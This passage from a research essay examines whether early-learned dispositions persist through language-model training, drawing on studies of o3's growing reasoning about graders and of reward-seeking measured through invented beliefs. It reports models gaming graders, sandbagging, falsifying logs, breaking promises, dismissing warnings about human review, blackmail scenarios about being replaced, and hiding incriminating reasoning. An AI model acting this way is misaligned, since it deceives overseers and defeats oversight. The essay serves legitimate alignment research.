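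The third test, on agents that play Atari games, gave mixed results. Across 57 games, with relatively few updates per unit of experience, repeatedly raising the learning rate beat both a constant rate and periodic resets of the network. But it did about as well as lowering the rate once over the whole run, so the later increases may have added nothing. Performance also dropped after each increase before recovering.

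In 20 games with four times the usual number of updates, cycling the learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ helped in several games but made training unstable in others, including *Seaquest* and *Krull*. Results improved considerably when the researchers stopped cycling after 40 million frames and kept the rate low afterward. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that plasticity loss in other agents is most pronounced very early in training. If the same is true here, it makes sense to intervene early.

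These results support the idea of a shared process only indirectly. Large updates can disturb almost any solution, so the same treatment may help with two different problems. Lyle and colleagues measured how much the features changed, but did not trace the removal of an old circuit, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

Language-model post-training uses much smaller updates than any that worked in the small transformer. If a typical weight is about 0.09 in the small transformer and 0.02 in a large language model, the learning rate of 0.001, which failed in the small transformer, changes its weights by about 1% per step, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate changes the larger model's weights by about 0.015%. This comparison is rough because wide networks can change their features with smaller relative steps. Still, nothing in the published recipes resembles raising the learning rate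 again to a level high enough to replace old features.

### Two opposite effects of on-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a model's early habits determine what it trains on later. This can protect an early solution. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect using the expected update from a response $y$, which is proportional to

$$A(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

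where $A(y)$ is the response's advantage and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model produces it. When a model stops producing some behavior, $\pi(y)$ approaches zero and the reward can no longer reinforce or correct that behavior. Suppose a model tends to cheat only on tasks it cannot solve. As it learns to solve all its training tasks, the cheating disappears from the data, but the tendency may remain for the day it meets a harder task. A good habit that the model needs only in rare situations would likewise stop receiving any reinforcement.

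Updates on other responses can still change such behavior. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* tracked a fixed set of responses written by the original models while training continued on new ones. The models became steadily less likely to produce even the correct responses in this set. Clipping did little to prevent this, because it limits changes only on the current training batch.

One such side effect was the loss of a whole style of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the model gradually gave up code, as the mixture model predicts when one style earns more reward. But it also gave up code on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems where code had initially worked better. A change of motive could spread in the same way to situations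 that training never tests.

Early learning can be replaced when new tasks expose a flaw in it. If a model has learned to pass programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, and developers add tests that catch this, hard-coding loses reward and ordinary learning can replace it. This does not require weight decay, unlike late replacement when the old and new solutions earn equal reward. New tasks that the old solution handles equally well leave it in place.

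Changing the tasks probably puts more pressure on some motives than on others. A model that aims at reward, or a schemer that wants a good training record, can adapt to whatever the new tasks reward. A model committed to honesty loses reward whenever a new task rewards undetected cheating. Varied tasks with flawed scoring could therefore replace a good disposition with a bad one more easily than the reverse. If the scoring is accurate, neither an honest model nor a reward-seeker loses reward, so changing the tasks would not remove the reward-seeker.

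How quickly the data changes also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) repeatedly gave a small network new random labels for the same handwritten digits. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks when the changes were sudden, but stayed near perfect when they were very gradual. They explain this theoretically by assuming that each small change in the data moves the best nearby solution only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it.

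On-policy data usually changes gradually, which should help a language model keep its ability to learn. But in Liu and Mou's theory, a network trained on gradually changing data keeps adjusting its original solution and never has to switch to a different one. Gradual change could therefore preserve both the model's ability to learn and a disposition it learned early in training.

### Tests in language-model post-training

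The most direct test is *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It compares reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and after 32 epochs of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. In a third condition, the researchers averaged the 32-epoch model's weights equally with those of the original model and reset a small number of neurons to their original values. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

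| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.9 points |
| 32 epochs | 10.0% | 14.9% | 4.9 points |
| 32 epochs, partly returned to the original | 5.4% | 17.5% | 12.1 points |

The overtrained model was slightly better at first but improved less. Its gradients were larger during reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less, which can happen with Adam when successive gradients point in conflicting directions. Its outputs also varied very little, with an average entropy of 0.024 compared with 0.184 after 2 epochs, so more groups of rollouts probably earned identical rewards and gave no training signal. A lack of exploration may therefore explain part of the weights' apparent rigidity. Raising the sampling temperature could help test this.

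Results on customer-service tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model were less consistent. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained version scored lower on retail tasks (70.3% against 78.3%) but higher on airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%), although Liu and colleagues describe it as worse on both. The mathematics result is still reasonable evidence that heavy fine-tuning can make later reinforcement learning less effective. The same resistance to later training might preserve either a good disposition that developers had trained in first or a bad one.

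Weight decay in pre-training may also affect how easily post-training changes a model's behavior, even though it does almost nothing during post-training itself. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight-decay coefficients, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including safety training. Coefficients above the usual 0.1 generally gave better results after fine-tuning. In one case, 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave a better model after fine-tuning. These tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't establish the same benefit for reinforcement learning.

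Larger models seem to resist plasticity loss for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each, and regularly tested how fast a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. A model with 5 million parameters began to learn more slowly right after the first rotation, and one with 83 million only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. Plasticity loss also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) suggests that size helps because larger networks handle later learning with units that overlap less with those used earlier. This makes new learning easier but may also leave more of the old solution intact.

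Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, apply Lyle and colleagues' framework to language models. To test whether a trained model behaves as if its features had stayed fixed, they predicted its outputs from a linear approximation around its starting weights. The prediction was close for four models trained with reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained with supervised fine-tuning, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. The small weight movement in reinforcement learning probably explains much of this, but the result is still evidence that the reinforcement-learning runs had not entered the phase in which grokking networks build new features.

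When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems it found difficult, and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to fail. The model solved a growing share of the test problems that the original had never solved, but gradually forgot how to solve easy ones. Training on the full range of problems brought no comparable gain. Of the runs described here, long ones on tasks the model cannot yet do seem most likely to change a disposition learned early. The forgetting suggests that they could also remove a good disposition that the new tasks no longer exercise.

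## Reasoning about reward in a large OpenAI training run

The nearest public evidence on whether motives change during realistic training comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. During reinforcement learning, o3 reasoned more and more about how its answers would be scored, and its behavior came to depend more on what it believed the scoring process would reward. Nobody has shown that either change came after reward had levelled off, so ordinary learning is the better explanation for both.

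### Metagaming during capability training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story, whether the model is in training, under evaluation or in use. In one example, a model facing an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would detect a workaround. Metagaming is broader than training-gaming because it includes reasoning that the model gets wrong or doesn't act on.

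The researchers compared checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from early to late in this stretch of training, and compared the late checkpoint with the production version of o3. An automated monitor checked for metagaming in the chain of thought, the reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. Some of the tests were alignment evaluations, which give the model a chance to deceive someone or break a rule, and the rest were hard engineering problems.

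The share of responses in which o3 wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations and stayed at zero on the engineering problems. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests at this stage, so the behavior must have spread from other tasks.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming. In a test called Log Falsification, where the model records readings that exceed a required limit and can falsify them to avoid penalties, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives mattered more than reasoning length. In another test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly in this version,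 but not in one where scoring below the threshold blocks deployment.

When the researchers asked afterwards, the late checkpoint was not significantly better than the early one at telling tests from real use. This suggests that training made o3 use an existing ability more often instead of giving it a new one. The model also searched more often for files that might contain the grader, so its actions changed as well as its written reasoning.

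More metagaming did not consistently lead to worse behavior. In one test, the model privately answers a survey about its aims, then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. The share of misaligned actions in this test went up and down without a significant net change, while in many others it rose or stayed high. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks, so the model probably didn't learn to think about graders by repeatedly cheating them. Thinking about graders could still have helped it work out what a task's tests required.

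Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that more recent training runs also showed increased metagaming, but they give no figures for them.

### A test with even and odd numbers

Alignment evaluations are complicated, so a model that mentions a grader in one may be reacting to many things at once. A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a much simpler test. The user asks for an even number, but a field in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn the reward. The gaming rate is the share of responses in which the model gives an odd number.

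The late checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than both the early checkpoint and production o3, even when the researchers reworded the instructions. The wording did have a large effect on the rates. The model did not follow the hint when the field's name suggested something bad, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was probably not treating every conspicuous field as an instruction. As training went on, it also increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade".

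The late checkpoint also put considerable effort into following the hint. When the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in, the model decoded it by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even after the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. A warning that a human would review its reasoning did not completely stop it either, and in some responses it decided the warning was a bluff. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a reversed version in which the user asked for an odd number, a grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

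Safety training took place between the late checkpoint and production o3. In the comments on the post, the researchers agree that this training is the likely reason for production o3's lower score. They leave open how much the training removed the tendency or only hid it, but say that the tendency was "definitely not completely undone". They also expect that production o3 often ignores the hint because it recognizes an alignment test, which it discusses at length in its reasoning. They had not yet tested whether that reasoning determines its answer.

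### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A model can mention its grader in its reasoning without acting on the grader's preferences, and it can also follow those preferences without mentioning them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what o3 believed about the grader and measured the effect on its behavior. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

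Each comparison used two copies of a checkpoint, fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. For example, one copy learned that the grader rewards double quotes in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. The second party's opposite preference matters because a helpful model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

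Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses the style that it believes the grader wants, and $R_2$ how often the second copy uses that same style, believing that the grader opposes it. The grader's influence is then

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader, and zero means that swapping the preferences made no difference.

Højmark and colleagues compared how much influence the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law had on the model at four evenly spaced checkpoints in the run, testing every pairing with three coding styles. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose between the early and late checkpoints against each of the other three parties, and the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 100% in each case. The balance between the other parties changed much less. Individual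 tests varied, and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained influence relative to users was only 17%.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a programming task, the model had to use a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

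| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

During training, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Training had not simply made it less honest, because when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one did. Log Falsification gave a similar result, in that the model's behavior differed little between the two beliefs early in the run and much more later.

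The main alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint was better at recalling the invented documents. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, and nearly all of those mentions were of the grader's preference. The increase remained when Højmark and colleagues counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of ten tests, so better recall may still explain part of the increase.

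Results were inconsistent in tests without fine-tuning, including those that simply stated the grader's preference in the prompt. In a set of five such tests, which included the even-and-odd task, the early checkpoint was more reward-seeking on two, the late checkpoint was more reward-seeking on two, and they tied on the fifth. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the late checkpoint more often reasons that an openly stated conflict is a test, which makes its answers hard to interpret. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the claim that reward-seeking increased rests mostly on the fine-tuning experiments, and that the toy environment is weaker evidence than its consistent ordering suggests.

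Visible reasoning is an equally unreliable measure. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, o3 wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of responses at both checkpoints, even though metagaming in the broader sense had become more common. So whether reasoning about reward appears to increase depends partly on what the classifier counts.

### Replacement, strengthening or suppression

A difference between two checkpoints can mean that training replaced one disposition with another, strengthened one the model already had, or suppressed the expression of one without removing it.

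Strengthening of an existing mechanism best fits the change from the early to the late checkpoint. The early checkpoint already wrote about graders in nearly a third of responses on some tests, and its promise-keeping already depended slightly on what it thought the grader wanted. Its ability to recognize tests also changed little. But the behavior could look the same if a new mechanism were gradually replacing the old one. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, the rule grew gradually while memorization still controlled the answers on new inputs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find the mechanism behind o3's earlier behavior and check whether it was still there at the late checkpoint.

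It is also unclear which motive had grown stronger. A commenter on the toy environment argues that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would take such obvious bait, because a schemer would avoid revealing its misalignment. One of the researchers replies that capability training had never punished the model for appearing misaligned, so even a schemer would have had little reason to hold back. The researcher adds that a model that first sought reward as a means to power might later seek it out of habit, without thinking about power at all. This resembles Mallen's suggestion that a schemer's unused machinery could atrophy. None of these tests could detect this change of motive, because the model would follow the grader both before and after it.

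Between the late checkpoint and production o3, the results differ from one test to another. The figures come from Schoen and Nitishinskaya.

| Test | Responses with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Safety training hardly changed how often o3 reasoned about oversight on the impossible coding task, and metagaming more than doubled on the sandbagging test. Safety training therefore did not generally replace reasoning about reward with reasoning from the developers' principles. Only Log Falsification shows the drop that such a replacement would produce, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has learned not to write down its metagaming.

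They suggest that safety training might leave metagaming in place because a model that already works out what each task rewards can pass the training by adjusting its guesses about the reward, without adopting the values the training is meant to teach. This applies the argument from equal reward to a real model, and it implies that an early habit of reward-seeking could survive later training that appears to work.

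They also mention in a footnote that reasoning about the reward process increased when OpenAI gave further capability training to models that had already had safety training. This could be a suppressed disposition returning or the models relearning the habit. Researchers could compare how many training steps the habit takes to return with how many it took to develop. A much faster return would suggest that safety training had left most of the habit intact, as one would expect from the small weight changes in other reinforcement-learning runs.

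### Whether reward had levelled off

Neither Schoen and Nitishinskaya nor Højmark and colleagues publishes a reward curve for the o3 run, so there is no direct evidence that reward had saturated when the model changed. It probably had not, at least on average. Developers have little reason to continue an expensive run meant to improve capabilities once scores stop rising, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was still improving late in its own run. If reward was still rising, o3 may have become more attentive to the grader because doing so earned more reward. The models of competing policies predict that this attention would grow under pressure from reward alone.

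Other models provide some evidence that reward can drive the change. Redwood Research trained two models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which they could earn reward by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then compared each model with its original version. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, swapping the grader's preference shifted coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned the hacking less strongly, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Both models had learned that satisfying the grader earned more reward than doing the intended task, so the two motives were not equally rewarded.

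Højmark and colleagues summarize a more direct result from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic found that the model's unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When its researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that attention to the grader had been raising the model's reward, but it doesn't prove it, because such interventions can also impair a model in other ways.

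Even while its average reward was rising, o3 could already have been earning full reward on some tasks, as R1-Zero did in its run. To look for late replacement, researchers would need checkpoints taken after reward had stopped rising on nearly all the training tasks, and would then have to test whether the grader's influence kept growing. Four checkpoints from a run with no published reward curve are not enough to settle this.

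### What survived alignment midtraining

The o3 studies follow a tendency that nobody introduced deliberately. OpenAI's alignment midtraining experiment, which used documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs, instead began with a known difference between models and followed it through post-training. Each version used about 340 million tokens of documents, including mock research papers, news articles and film plots in which an AI faced a choice. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

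The difference persisted most on questions about the scenarios behind the documents and was smaller on questions drawn from an AI-safety textbook. OpenAI writes in its introduction that the effect of the documents about bad behavior tends to disappear during reasoning post-training, even in familiar settings. It would be more accurate to say that the effect shrinks, because OpenAI's own multiple-choice results still show a clear difference afterwards.

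During reinforcement learning, scores on these questions stayed level or fell slightly in the version trained on good behavior and the version that had skipped the documents. In the version trained on bad behavior, they rose and then fell. This pattern would be unexpected if reinforcement learning were gradually replacing both instilled dispositions with a common one.

The versions trained on good and bad behavior differed on only two of the conversation tests. The version trained on good behavior did better on a test that gave the model an incentive to blackmail a person who was about to replace it. On the other test, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on bad behavior did better. Both versions matched or beat the version trained without the documents on every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment made the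 subject more prominent to the models, whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly.

In tests where the models acted as agents, the version trained on good behavior scored best on Log Falsification and on a test of collusion between agents. It scored worst on a test of whether the model would check a long set of financial records properly. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

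The experiment is weak evidence that reinforcement learning replaces dispositions, because training on the documents may never have given the models dispositions that affected realistic behavior. The models also went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which could have removed part of the documents' effect. But the results show that training on documents of this kind does not reliably determine a model's later behavior, for better or worse.

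OpenAI gives no reward curve here either. The models scored as well on science questions and programming problems as OpenAI expected for their size and training, which suggests that they were still learning to solve problems for much of the run. Ordinary learning is therefore enough to explain why their scores rose on every conversation test except blackmail. The higher scores may not reflect better motives, since the models could have become better at recognizing alignment tests, and OpenAI did not control for this.

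### Evidence from later models

All the detailed checkpoint comparisons come from one developer, and those on reasoning about reward come from a single run. But Anthropic's findings suggest that attention to graders is not unique to OpenAI's models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early snapshots already speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Studies that rely on written reasoning would miss these cases.

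OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) distinguishes metagaming from what it calls oversight gaming, in which the model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's responses when the model reasoned at length.

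These figures describe a finished model, so they don't show when in training its habits formed or whether reward was still rising at the time. They also make the method used on o3 less reliable for its successors. If a later model writes less about its grader, reward may influence it less, or it may only have stopped mentioning reward. Experiments that change a model's beliefs avoid this problem as long as the model accepts the invented documents as true, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether more capable models will.
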